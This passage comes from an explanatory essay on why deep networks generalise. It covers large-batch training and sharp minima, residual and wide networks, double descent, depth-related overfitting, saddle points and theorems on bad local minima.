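Keskar and colleagues offer an informal explanation for all this. It starts from the random error in each batch's gradient, which shrinks with the square root of the batch size. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 5,000 examples makes this error about 4.4 times smaller.

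Suppose a model has one weight, and its loss has two valleys, one extending 0.1 to either side of its floor and the other extending 2. If the noise in a single small-batch update shifts the weight by about 0.2, the weight will soon jump out of the narrow valley but would stay in the wide one. With the larger batch, the shift is only about 0.045, so the narrow valley can hold the weight. In this account, noise makes sharp minima hard to stay in but doesn't guide training towards flat ones. A run keeps moving until it reaches a valley wide enough to contain it.

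Several further experiments fit this account. When the networks were trained for 100 epochs, test accuracy dropped sharply once the batch size passed about 15,000 for the TIMIT network and about 500 for the shallow CIFAR-10 network, or about 2% and 1% of the training data. Keskar and colleagues interpret these thresholds as the point at which the noise becomes too weak to push the weights out of the first basin they enter. Sharpness also rose with batch size, but much more slowly from around the threshold onwards. This is a little awkward for the theory, since it suggests that much of the increase in sharpness came before accuracy dropped.

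Small-batch runs also ended 3 to 10 times as far from their starting weights as large-batch runs. This would be expected if large batches leave a network in the nearest basin, although a run with fewer updates also has fewer chances to move. Early in training, while the loss was still high, sharpness was similar for both batch sizes. As the loss fell, sharpness rose quickly in the large-batch runs. In the small-batch runs it stayed about level and then declined, which the paper describes as exploration followed by settling into a flat minimum.

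In the most informative test, Keskar and colleagues trained a network for 100 epochs with batches of 256 and saved the weights after each epoch. They then trained from each of these 100 sets of weights for another 100 epochs with large batches. The large-batch runs that started from the first few epochs' weights still ended at sharp minima with poor test accuracy, while those that started from later weights reached flatter minima and better accuracy.

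Large-batch training can therefore reach a flat minimum if it starts close enough to one, but it fails to find one from random weights. Some of the improvement in accuracy must come from the earlier small-batch training, but the drop in sharpness is harder to dismiss because the large-batch stage itself had not changed. Based on this result, the paper suggests raising the batch size gradually during training.

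None of this is a proof. Keskar and colleagues list as open questions whether it can be proved that large batches typically lead to sharp minima, and how common sharp minima are compared with flat ones. Formal theories of mini-batch noise came later, including one for Adam in Cattaneo and Shigida's *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026).

### Later measurements of batch size and sharpness

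The informal account nevertheless spread widely. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations*, a survey by He, Xue and colleagues (2021), described it as widely held but also listed researchers who disputed it. The disputes are mostly over whether the large-batch gap is unavoidable and whether sharpness causes it. The claim that large-batch training usually ends in sharper regions has held up better.

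*Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) reports that Hessian eigenvalues, computed directly without the box search, were also higher after large-batch training. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 at a fixed learning rate and found that the largest eigenvalue levelled off at a lower value with smaller batches. The size of the effect varies a great deal. In one experiment in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness settled at 190.8 with batches of 50 and 207.4 with batches of 1,000, a difference of less than 10%.

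Johannsen trained a convolutional network with about 814,000 weights on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs, without weight decay, at batch sizes from 32 to 2,048. The network reached 100% training accuracy every time, but average test accuracy fell from 85.52% at the smallest batch size to 83.27% at the largest. In a separate comparison, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, a measure of sharpness, was 0.19 for a network trained with batches of 32 and 2.24 for one trained with batches of 1,024. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights raised the training loss by 158% in the first network and 1,932% in the second.

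Johannsen only partly compensated for the larger batches, raising the learning rate 20-fold from the smallest batch size to the largest while the batch size grew 64-fold. The experiment confirms that minima become sharper and accuracy falls as the batch grows, but it does not show whether a fuller adjustment would have restored the accuracy.

Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, likewise found that sharpness and the train-test gap both increased with batch size on two networks. The relation did not hold across different optimisers, which is a reason for caution about step 4, since that step requires the relation to hold across changes in depth.

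### Deep and shallow networks in the same tables

Keskar and colleagues' accuracy and sharpness tables also contain two comparisons between a deep and a shallow network, and both go against step 4. On CIFAR-10, the deep network had higher test accuracy with both small batches (89.24% against 80.04%) and large batches (87.26% against 77.26%). On CIFAR-100, it led by 13.5 points with small batches and 11.4 with large ones.

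With small batches, the deep networks also ended at flatter minima than the shallow ones. Their sharpness was 8.68 on CIFAR-10 and 12.83 on CIFAR-100, against 28.58 and 29.85 for the shallow networks, and measurements in the smaller box and in the random directions gave the same ranking. With large batches, the deep network was sharper than the shallow one on both data sets when measured in the whole box at ε = 0.001, but flatter on both when measured in the random directions.

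With large batches, the deep network lost less accuracy than the shallow one on CIFAR-10 (1.98 points against 2.78) but more on CIFAR-100 (5.27 against 3.13). Two pairs of networks are too few to show whether depth makes large batches more harmful.

Comparing networks that differ in both depth and batch size raises another problem for step 4. On CIFAR-10, the deep network trained with large batches had a sharpness of 925, against 29 for the shallow network trained with small batches, yet the deep network was 7 points more accurate on the test images. On CIFAR-100, the deep network's sharpness was 422 against 30, and its test accuracy was 8 points higher. Sharpness may still matter when the network stays the same, but step 4 compares minima of different networks, and in these tables the network at the sharper minimum often has the higher test accuracy.

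The comparisons also cannot show that depth helped, because the two networks differ in many other ways. The deep one has far more weights and uses 3 × 3 filters, with 64 per layer at first and 512 by the end. The shallow one has 64 filters of 5 × 5 in each of its two convolutional layers, and these move across the image two pixels at a time, which discards detail early. The deep network is plain, but with thirteen convolutional layers it fitted the data easily, so it did not have the training failure seen in much deeper plain networks.

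### Closing the gap without flattening the minimum

If sharp minima cause the large-batch gap, a change to the training that closes the gap should also make the minimum flat. Keskar and colleagues tried several remedies and found that the gap and the sharpness did not change together.

Conservative training takes three Adam steps on each batch instead of one, with a small penalty for moving away from the weights the network had at the start of the batch. This raised large-batch accuracy in five of the six networks. For the deep CIFAR-100 network it closed nearly the whole gap (62.51% against 63.08% with small batches), yet the minimum was still 28 times as sharp as the small-batch one. On TIMIT, accuracy rose by 2.5 points while sharpness tripled, from 311 to 928. Since the method takes more steps, the improvement would also fit the view that large-batch runs suffer from too few updates.

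Adversarial training, which adds examples altered to mislead the network, left accuracy and sharpness about the same.

The remedy that worked best was data augmentation, in which the network trains on altered copies of the images. Keskar and colleagues flipped images horizontally, rotated them by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to a fifth of their size. They used the augmented images with both batch sizes:

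| Network | Test, small batch | Test, large batch | Sharpness, large batch | Sharpness, large batch without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 83.63% | 82.50% | 232 | 707 |
| Deep, CIFAR-10 | 89.82% | 90.26% | 469 | 925 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-100 | 54.55% | 53.03% | 104 | 259 |
| Deep, CIFAR-100 | 63.05% | 65.88% | 271 | 422 |

The gap shrank for the shallow networks and disappeared for the deep ones. On CIFAR-100 the deep network did better with large batches than with small ones. On CIFAR-10 the deep network's large-batch accuracy was 0.44 points higher, which is less than the spread between its runs, so the two batch sizes did about equally well.

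Augmentation made the large-batch minima flatter, by a third to two thirds, so sharpness and the gap moved in the same direction. But for the deep CIFAR-10 network, the remaining sharpness of 469 was still 54 times the small-batch figure of 8.68 from the runs without augmentation, and the paper describes the small-batch results with augmentation as similar. If sharpness were what mattered, a minimum this sharp should have lowered test accuracy, but it did not. Keskar and colleagues suggest that the remaining sharpness may mean the network is sensitive to images found in neither the training nor the test set, but their experiments did not test this.

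## The case that deep and wide networks generalise well

Keskar and colleagues' deep and shallow networks differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of depth. Residual networks allow a cleaner comparison because one can add blocks of the same kind and change little else. When Kaiming He and colleagues did this in the 2015 paper that introduced residual networks, test error kept falling past 100 layers.

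On ImageNet, the error of residual networks on held-out photographs fell from 27.88% with 18 layers to 25.03% with 34, 22.85% with 50, 21.75% with 101 and 21.43% with 152. Part of the drop between 34 and 50 layers comes from a design change, because the three deepest networks use a few skip connections with their own weights. A 34-layer network with the same kind of connection had an error of 24.52%, still about three points higher than the 152-layer network. The 34-layer residual network also had considerably lower training error than the 18-layer one, the reverse of what happens in plain networks.

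The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Layers | Weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 8.75% |
| 32 | 0.46 million | 7.51% |
| 44 | 0.66 million | 7.17% |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 6.97% |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 6.43% |
| 1,202 | 19.4 million | 7.93% |

The 110-layer figure is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%, so the gain from 56 to 110 layers is probably closer to a third of a percentage point than to half a point.

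These results, for networks of up to 110 layers on CIFAR-10 and 152 on ImageNet, contradict step 4 as it stands. They are consistent with a narrower version in which depth does harm only where it roughens the loss landscape, since the landscapes Li and colleagues plotted for residual networks stayed smooth at these depths. The last row of the table needs separate discussion.

### Width in place of depth

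Residual networks for CIFAR-10 are thin, with few filters per layer. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) asked whether adding filters would help more than adding layers. They suspected that many blocks in a very deep residual network learn little, because the gradient can bypass them through the skip connections.

Doubling the number of layers doubles the number of weights, while doubling the width quadruples it. A fair comparison therefore pairs a very deep thin network with a much shallower wide one:

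| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 layers, original width | 10.2 million | 4.92% | 22.71% |
| 40 layers, 4 times as wide | 8.9 million | 4.53% | 21.18% |
| 16 layers, 8 times as wide | 11.0 million | 4.27% | 20.43% |
| 28 layers, 10 times as wide | 36.5 million | 4.00% | 19.25% |

The 1,001-layer network uses a later, improved block design. Its error was lower with batches of 64 (4.62%) than with the batches of 128 used for the table, but the wide networks' error was lower still. The 40-layer network also trained eight times as fast as the 1,001-layer one, because graphics processors handle a few large layers more efficiently than many small ones.

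The network in the bottom row has the lowest test error in the table, although it has more than three times as many weights as the one in the top row and about 730 weights per training image. On the textbook view, a network with that many weights should overfit badly.

Depth still helped at a given width, up to a point. In a separate set of runs with networks 10 times the original width, CIFAR-10 error fell from 4.56% at 16 layers to 4.44% at 22 and 4.17% at 28. With networks 8 times the original width, it fell from 4.81% at 16 layers to 4.38% at 22, then rose to 4.66% at 40. Zagoruyko and Komodakis attribute the rise to the number of weights, which would need stronger regularisation (any technique that discourages a network from fitting accidental details). Widening the 28-layer network from 10 to 12 times the original width also raised error slightly, from 4.17% to 4.33%.

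Depth helped a little more on ImageNet. An 18-layer network with three times the usual width and 101.8 million weights had an error of 24.06%, while a 34-layer network with twice the usual width and 86 million weights had 23.39%. The deeper network also had slightly lower error in two other pairings of similar size. But a 50-layer network with some of its layers doubled in width had a lower error (21.9%) than the 152-layer network (22.16%), so wider layers made up for the smaller depth.

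### Why test error can fall a second time

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows, a curve they named double descent. The textbook view, which these wide networks contradict, includes only the first fall and rise, which form a U. In that view, a model with too few weights cannot capture the pattern in its data, one with too many also captures the noise, and the best size lies in between. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues found that test error peaks at about the size where the model can just fit its training data exactly, called the interpolation threshold, and falls again beyond it.

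Belkin and colleagues' clearest example is a two-layer network with fixed random weights in the first layer, so that training sets only the second. The first layer's outputs are called features. They trained versions of this model with increasing numbers of features on 10,000 handwritten digits. With fewer than 10,000 features, the model could not fit every digit. With exactly 10,000 there was one perfect fit, which was useless on new digits. With more than 10,000 there were infinitely many perfect fits, and they used the one with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. Test error then fell below the lowest point of the U.

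A small example shows why the extra features help. Suppose a linear model must answer 1 for its only training example, where its one feature has the value 0.1. The weight has to be 10, so the model answers 10 on a new example where the feature is 1. Suppose we add a second feature, which has the value 1 on the training example. Many pairs of weights now fit, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.10 and 0.99. With those weights, the larger model answers about 0.1 on a new example where the first feature is 1 and the second is 0. The smaller model's answer is much larger because it could fit the training example only by putting a large weight on a feature that was barely present there.

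The same thing happens on a larger scale near the threshold. When Belkin and colleagues fitted a curve through ten points, the size of the weights (scaled for the number of features) was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother. The explanation assumes that smooth functions suit real problems, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber needed a similar assumption about short descriptions.

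A network with both layers trained gave a similar curve. With 4,000 digits and ten classes, the threshold came at about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden neurons. The training procedure here does not explicitly select small weights, and Belkin and colleagues could only conjecture that SGD tends to find them.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect in modern networks. They trained 18-layer residual networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with random labels on 15% of the training images. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak at about the width where the network could first fit its training set, and fell again. The peak was sharpest with wrong labels. Without them, there was still a peak on CIFAR-100 but only a plateau on CIFAR-10.

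Nakkiran and colleagues explain the peak in test error informally. A network that can only just fit its training data has effectively one way to do so, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels badly damages its predictions on other inputs. A much wider network has many perfect fits, and SGD finds one that memorises the wrong labels while mostly preserving the network's predictions on other inputs. They call the mechanism in deep networks an open question.

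"Deep Double Descent" measures a model's complexity by the largest number of examples its training procedure can fit almost perfectly, rather than by its number of weights. Test error can peak when this number is close to the size of the training set. The number grows with training time, so a wide network's test error can fall, rise and fall again over a single run. More data can also raise test error by moving the peak. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000 because the larger set was close to the most they could fit.

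Researchers have since looked for a measure of complexity that falls as networks grow. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimated how many parameters a network effectively uses. Past the threshold, the estimate fell for test images but kept rising for training images. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), larger models in the second descent fit about as well but are easier to compress, which recalls the description-length argument for flat minima. It also traces double descent to work by the physicist Manfred Opper, some three decades before Belkin and colleagues.

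One of the original examples of a second descent in test error may be weaker than it looked. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) examines a network experiment on handwritten digits in which the second descent begins exactly where the method of choosing starting weights changes. The larger networks, which start from random weights, are simpler by the paper's measure, so test error may fall because of the change of method rather than the increase in size. The objection concerns that data set, and the paper still finds a second descent in other models.

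The main limitation of these experiments for the argument about depth is that they enlarged networks by adding width or features. Nakkiran and colleagues scaled the number of filters in their 18-layer networks and the size of the layers in six-layer transformers. Their results show that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still do well on new data, but not what happens when the extra weights come from extra layers.

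### Deep networks that fit their data and test worse

The 1,202-layer residual network is the simplest evidence that extra layers can make a network generalise worse. He and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 without difficulty, to a training error below 0.1%. Their 110-layer network had a similar training error but a lower test error, 6.43% against 7.93%. They blamed overfitting, since 19.4 million weights may be too many for 50,000 small photographs, and pointed out that they had used none of the strong regularisation common on this data set.

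Nichani and colleagues trained residual networks at 18 depths from 10 to 100 layers to find where added depth starts to hurt generalisation. The networks had 16, 32 or 64 filters in the first stage. Each network trained for 500 epochs on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, augmented with flips and shifts, and the results were averaged over three runs. All the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. At all three widths, test loss fell with depth to a minimum and then rose, whereas adding width at a fixed depth lowered test error.

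Test loss also rose with depth when the training set was cut to 5,000 images, and in plain convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a downsized version of ImageNet. Some of the deepest plain networks did no better than fully connected networks, which treat neighbouring pixels no differently from distant pixels. In residual networks with only 8 filters in the first stage, test loss levelled off without clearly rising. Those networks were too narrow to fit their training data even at large depths, so they had not reached the range where extra depth does harm.

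Nichani and colleagues conclude that the deep networks generalise poorly because of their capacity, not because they are difficult to train. They did not measure sharpness, so the residual-network experiments alone do not show whether the deeper networks ended at sharper minima. The stronger argument comes from models that involve no search for a minimum.

### A model with no landscape to blame

As a convolutional network becomes infinitely wide, training it with a small learning rate gives the same predictions as a fixed formula. The formula measures the similarity between a new image and every training image, using the convolutional neural tangent kernel, and uses these similarities to combine the training labels. Depth changes the kernel. Because the formula gives the predictions directly, they do not depend on where training starts or which minimum it reaches.

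Nichani and colleagues applied this method to 500 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and trucks. The predictor fitted the training images perfectly at every depth, but as layers were added its test loss again fell and then rose, and past a critical depth its accuracy on new images dropped.

To see why, they removed the ReLUs. The similarity of two images x and x′ is then

similarity = sum over all pixels i and j of Θ(i, j) × x(i) × x′(j)

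where the table of numbers Θ states how much pixel i of one image and pixel j of the other count together. For a network that averages its pixels at the end, Θ starts with a 1 in every place. The similarity then depends only on the total brightness of each image, which is a poor way to recognise anything.

For images that are a single row of pixels, with filters three pixels wide, each extra layer changes the table by the rule

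new Θ(i, j) = Θ(i−1, j−1) + Θ(i, j) + Θ(i+1, j+1)

with zeros for positions outside the image. In a row of four pixels, the entries that pair each pixel with itself start at 1, 1, 1, 1 and become 2, 3, 3, 2 after one layer and 5, 8, 8, 5 after two. The entry that pairs the first pixel with the last stays at 1, because all its neighbours in the sum lie outside the image. As layers accumulate, the weight on neighbouring pixels shrinks by about 8% per layer relative to the weight on single pixels. For pixels two apart the figure is 24%, and for pixels three apart it is 62%.

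At great depth, the model's similarity measure pairs each pixel only with itself, so it ignores how pixels vary together. At moderate depth, it combines nearby pixels over a useful distance. The model's test error is U-shaped in depth because the similarity measure is poor at both extremes and good in between.

The theory splits test error into bias, the error that would remain if every training label were right, and variance, the error that noise in the labels adds. If the true rule gives pixel i the weight β(i), the bias falls as Θ moves towards the table with entries β(i) × β(j). The variance is lowest when Θ is proportional to the inverse of the table of covariances between pixels. Depth therefore helps while it moves Θ towards these targets and does harm once it moves Θ away from them.

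Nichani and colleagues checked the first part on 100 images of handwritten zeros and ones. They defined the true rule as one that fits all 100, trained on random sets of ten of these images, and measured the loss on all 100, averaged over 20 trials. The loss fell and then rose as depth increased, and it was lowest near the depth where Θ best matched the true rule.

Depth does harm here by changing which function the model prefers to learn, but the mechanism is quite specific. If the edges of the image wrap round, making the last pixel a neighbour of the first, the table keeps the same proportions at every depth, so adding layers has no effect. Real networks also have ReLUs, finite width and weights that change a lot during training, which the linear theory doesn't cover.

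### Thousand-layer networks that recovered

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, removed much of the overfitting in a very deep network by changing the order of operations inside each block. Such a small change should not have worked if depth made overfitting unavoidable.

The original residual block applies a ReLU after the addition, so the signal on the skip path has its negative values removed after every block, 333 times in a 1,001-layer network. The new block applies batch normalisation and the ReLU before its weights and leaves the signal unchanged after the addition. The last block's output is therefore the first block's input plus the sum of what each block added, and the gradient can flow back just as directly.

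These are the median test errors over five runs on CIFAR-10:

| Layers | Original block | New block |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 6.61% | 6.37% |
| 164 | 5.93% | 5.46% |
| 1,001 | 7.61% | 4.92% |

Going from 164 to 1,001 layers raised the error by 1.7 points with the original block and lowered it by half a point with the new one. The networks in each row have the same depth and almost the same number of weights, so depth alone cannot have caused the poor result at 1,001 layers.

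The 1,001-layer network's training loss fell very slowly at first with the original block, but with the new block it reached the lowest training loss of all the models in the study. In the 110-layer and 164-layer networks, the new block ended with slightly higher training loss but lower test error, which looks like regularisation. He and colleagues think batch normalisation works better in the new position because it now rescales the input to every weight layer.

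Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, kept the original block but switched off a random set of blocks for each training batch, so that the signal bypassed them through the skip connections. A block's chance of staying on fell from almost 1 for the first blocks to one half for the last. In a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, about 40 were active on average, which cut training time by a quarter. At test time all the blocks were active, and each block's output was multiplied by its chance of staying on during training.

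Random dropping reduced CIFAR-10 error from 6.41% to 5.25% for the 110-layer network and from 6.67% to 4.91% for a 1,202-layer network. With dropping, the deeper network had the lower error.

The 6.67% error came from the same 1,202-layer design that had given 7.93% a few months earlier. Huang and colleagues trained it for 300 epochs, against fewer than 200 in the original experiment, and chose the best epoch using 5,000 images held back from training. In their experiments, going from 110 to 1,202 layers without dropping any during training raised the error by about a quarter of a percentage point. Much of the original increase therefore seems to have come from how the network was trained.

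They attribute the improvement to larger gradients in the first layers throughout training, and to the finished network behaving like an average of many networks of different depths. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) still describes the method as popular.

With both remedies, added depth still does harm, but mostly in deeper networks. In *Learning Strict Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2018), networks with the new kind of block had an error of 5.66% on CIFAR-10 at 200 layers and 5.96% at 254. The harm also varies with the block and the training recipe. These results and the 1,001-layer one come from different designs and recipes, so they don't show which depth is best.

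### Small data sets and large ones

Most of the evidence that depth hurts comes from small data sets that the networks fit completely. Networks trained on large data sets often don't fit them completely. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting a data set exactly takes about as many weights as the number of examples times the number of classes. For ImageNet, with roughly a million examples and a thousand classes, this is about a billion weights, more than many ImageNet classifiers had at the time. They conclude that the classical U-shaped curve describes such networks better than the second descent does.

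Nichani and colleagues use the same distinction to reconcile their results with the success of deeper networks on ImageNet. In those experiments the training loss stayed well above zero, so extra layers could still improve the fit. This explains why practitioners can add layers for years without seeing test error rise. It also means that little can be inferred from the U-shape about a network that is still far from fitting its data.

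*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally does not appear when researchers enlarge language models or vision transformers (transformers that classify images). This may be because early stopping and SGD both tend to remove the peak in test error.

Deeper networks can generalise worse even with a large data set, however. In the 2016 experiments of He and colleagues on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, a 200-layer network with the original block had a higher error than a 152-layer one (21.8% against 21.3%) despite a lower training error. With the new block, the 200-layer network had the lower error, at 20.7% against 21.1%. Huang and colleagues found that randomly dropping blocks did not improve a 152-layer network on ImageNet, where the error was 21.98% with dropping and 21.78% without. This kind of regularisation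 helps less when the network has not overfitted much.

### Depth since 2025

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, was one of the last areas still using mostly shallow networks, typically with two to five layers. Earlier attempts to add layers had improved results little or made them worse. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) reports large gains from networks of up to 1,024 layers. Its agents learned to steer simulated robots to a commanded position, and were scored by the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent near the goal.

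Networks of up to 64 layers scored 2 to 5 times as high as the usual four-layer networks on robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times as high in long mazes, and more than 50 times as high on some humanoid-robot tasks. Scores often jumped at a particular depth. With four layers the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target, with 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall.

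Networks with eight layers of 256 neurons outperformed the widest four-layer networks, which had 2,048 neurons per layer, in all three environments where the researchers compared them. Larger batches made little difference to the four-layer networks but improved the deeper networks' results on the humanoid task.

The networks had a skip connection around every four layers and a normalisation step in each layer, so the result again depends on a design that makes deep networks trainable. The scores are also weaker evidence about generalisation than they appear, because the agent gathers its own data as it learns. A deeper network that acts better also collects better data, and there is no fixed training set from which to calculate a train-test gap.

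Language models raise a different doubt about depth, which is whether they make good use of their layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes experiments that altered what individual layers computed and traced the effect on later layers. The models did not build further on earlier results in the second half of their layers, and they did not use more layers in sequence for harder inputs.

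The same study compared models of different depths by fitting a linear map that predicts one model's internal signals from the other's. Layers at the same relative position matched best, so the middle of a shallow model corresponded to the middle of a deep one. The deeper model seems to spread the same computation over more layers. Kaiming He and colleagues found a hint of this in 2015, when they saw that each layer of a deeper residual network changed the signal less.

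This may help explain why, as Everett notes, the largest language models have stayed at around a hundred layers. The problem differs from the one in step 4, since layers that repeat or refine earlier work waste computing time without necessarily making the model worse on new text.

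## Do deep networks get stuck in bad local minima?

Step 2 of the argument is that training ends in a bad minimum or a sharp one. The worry about bad minima is older. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers trained small networks whose results varied from run to run. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) says this reputation for unreliability helped push the field towards methods with convex loss functions, for which every local minimum is a global one. Researchers later noticed that larger networks performed about equally well on repeated runs. Either bad minima were rare in large networks, or training avoided them.

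### Saddle points in many dimensions

At a critical point, the gradient is zero. If each curvature there were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, a critical point of a network with two weights would have a one in four chance of being a minimum, because both curvatures would have to be positive. With 100 weights, the chance would be about one in 10³⁰.

Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, used a more careful version of this argument from statistical physics. For random smooth functions of many variables, the curvatures at a critical point follow a semicircle-shaped distribution whose position depends on the loss at that point. At the global minimum the whole semicircle lies above zero, and at higher losses it shifts down, so more of the curvatures are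 negative. Critical points far above the lowest loss are therefore almost always saddles, and nearly all local minima have a loss close to the lowest.

A network's loss is not a random function, so Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They looked for critical points with Newton's method, which divides each step by the curvature and so moves towards saddles as readily as minima. Critical points with higher loss had a larger share of negative curvatures, as the theory predicts. The distribution of curvatures was not quite a semicircle and had a large peak at zero.

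That peak means that the loss surface is nearly flat around these saddles, which can make training slow. Near a saddle, each update of gradient descent multiplies the distance along a downward direction by 1 + η × c, where η is the learning rate and c is the size of the curvature in that direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, getting ten times as far from the saddle takes 25 updates if c = 1 and about 23,000 if c = 0.001. A run that stops early on such a plateau is easy to mistake for one in a bad local minimum.

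### The spin-glass model

Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive a similar picture from the structure of a network. Like the gradients in Balduzzi and colleagues' calculation, the output of a ReLU network is a sum over open paths. With H layers of weights, each path contributes its input times the product of its H weights. After several simplifications, the loss becomes, up to constants,

loss = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) × sum over all i₁, …, i_H of X(i₁, …, i_H) × w(i₁) × … × w(i_H)

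where the X are independent random numbers from a bell curve, the squares of the weights w add up to Λ, and Λ grows with the size of the network. Physicists know this formula as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet whose atoms point in irregular directions.

For large Λ, the critical points with few downward directions all lie in a band just above the global minimum. The top of the band is at −2Λ√((H−1)/H), or about −1,633 for H = 3 layers and Λ = 1,000, on a scale where the average loss is zero. Critical points above the band almost always have many downward directions, so descent should not get stuck there.

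To compare this with real networks, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden neurons, on handwritten digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. Small networks sometimes ended at poor solutions, but the results of different runs became more similar as width increased. The correlation between a run's training loss and its test loss fell from 0.76 at 25 neurons to 0.41 at 500, so finding the lowest training loss became less useful for lowering test loss.

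The simplifications are severe, and Choromanska and colleagues call them "possibly unrealistic". In a real network one input feeds many paths, so the X are not independent, and the input also determines which paths are open. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, points out that the training labels also drop out of the formula, so the landscape would be the same whatever the network had to learn. Both the theory and the digit experiment make networks larger at a fixed depth, so neither tests the effect of adding layers. The deep plain networks that could not fit CIFAR-10 show that size alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

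### What the theorems cover

Kawaguchi proved a firmer result for deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs and multiply their input by one weight matrix after another. With squared error and mild conditions on the data, every local minimum is a global minimum at any depth and width, and every other critical point is a saddle. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) gives a simpler proof by showing that each local minimum of the deep model corresponds to a local minimum of the shallow model. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result to every differentiable convex loss and shows that it can fail for convex losses that are not differentiable.

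Depth still makes these landscapes harder to descend. One example is a chain of layers with one weight each, trained to output 1 when the input is 1. With two layers, the loss is ½(1 − w₁w₂)². Its curvatures are 1 and −1 when both weights are zero, so the loss curves downward in one direction. With three layers, all the curvatures are zero when the weights are zero. The loss falls if all three weights grow together, but only very slowly at first. With ten layers and every weight at 0.1, each component of the gradient is about 10⁻⁹ in size. Kawaguchi proved that saddles without any negative curvature exist in linear networks with two or more hidden layers, but not in those with one.

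Most positive results for nonlinear networks require a very wide layer. *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2017) proves that almost all local minima are global if one layer has more neurons than there are training examples, the layers after it get no wider, and the activation function is smooth. *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs* (2017) gives a similar result for a class of convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, the width condition requires a layer with more than 50,000 neurons.

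Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *On the Loss Landscape of a Class of Deep Neural Networks*, spread that requirement over the whole network. They connect N hidden neurons, taken from any layers, directly to the output, where N is the number of training examples. The proof works as follows:

1. Write the outputs of the N neurons on the N examples as an N × N table.
2. For almost every setting of the hidden weights, the rows of this table are independent, so some choice of output weights fits any set of labels exactly.
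3. The loss is convex in the output weights, so moving them in a straight line towards that choice never takes the loss above its starting value.

From any point in the landscape, there is a path to near-zero loss along which the loss never increases, so the landscape has no bad valleys. The proof covers smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, but not the ReLU.

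Theorems about ordinary skip connections guarantee less. Wang and colleagues review a theorem that when a network adds its input directly to the signal reaching the output layer, none of its local minima is worse than the best linear model. This is a weak guarantee on CIFAR-10, where Balduzzi and colleagues' linear model classified 40% of test images correctly.

Wang and colleagues replace the linear model with a two-layer ReLU network, which is a much better standard. But their result is almost uninformative for images, because their limit on the depth of minima worse than this standard shrinks, at best, in proportion to m^(−1/n), where m is the width and n the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so even a million neurons would reduce the limit by less than half a per cent compared with a single neuron.

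### Bad minima that exist and bad minima that training reaches

Bad local minima are easy to construct. A single ReLU neuron with one weight w, input 1 and target 1 has the loss (1 − ReLU(w))². For any negative w, the output is 0, the loss is 1 and the gradient is zero. Gradient descent therefore never changes w, although w = 1 would give a loss of zero.

Smooth activation functions and great width do not rule out bad local minima either. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) disproved an older theorem that wide sigmoid networks with one hidden layer have none. It showed that, for common smooth activation functions and many more training examples than values in each input, some set of labels produces a bad minimum at any depth and width. For a wide class of activation functions, networks have no bad minima with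 one or two training examples, but bad minima appear with three.

This is compatible with the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues, since a landscape without bad valleys can still have flat ledges. A point inside a ledge is a local minimum because no nearby point has lower loss, but a path can cross the ledge at constant loss and then descend. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, constructed minima of this kind in sigmoid networks. They also proved that in extremely wide networks whose later layers narrow, every bad minimum lies on such a ledge.

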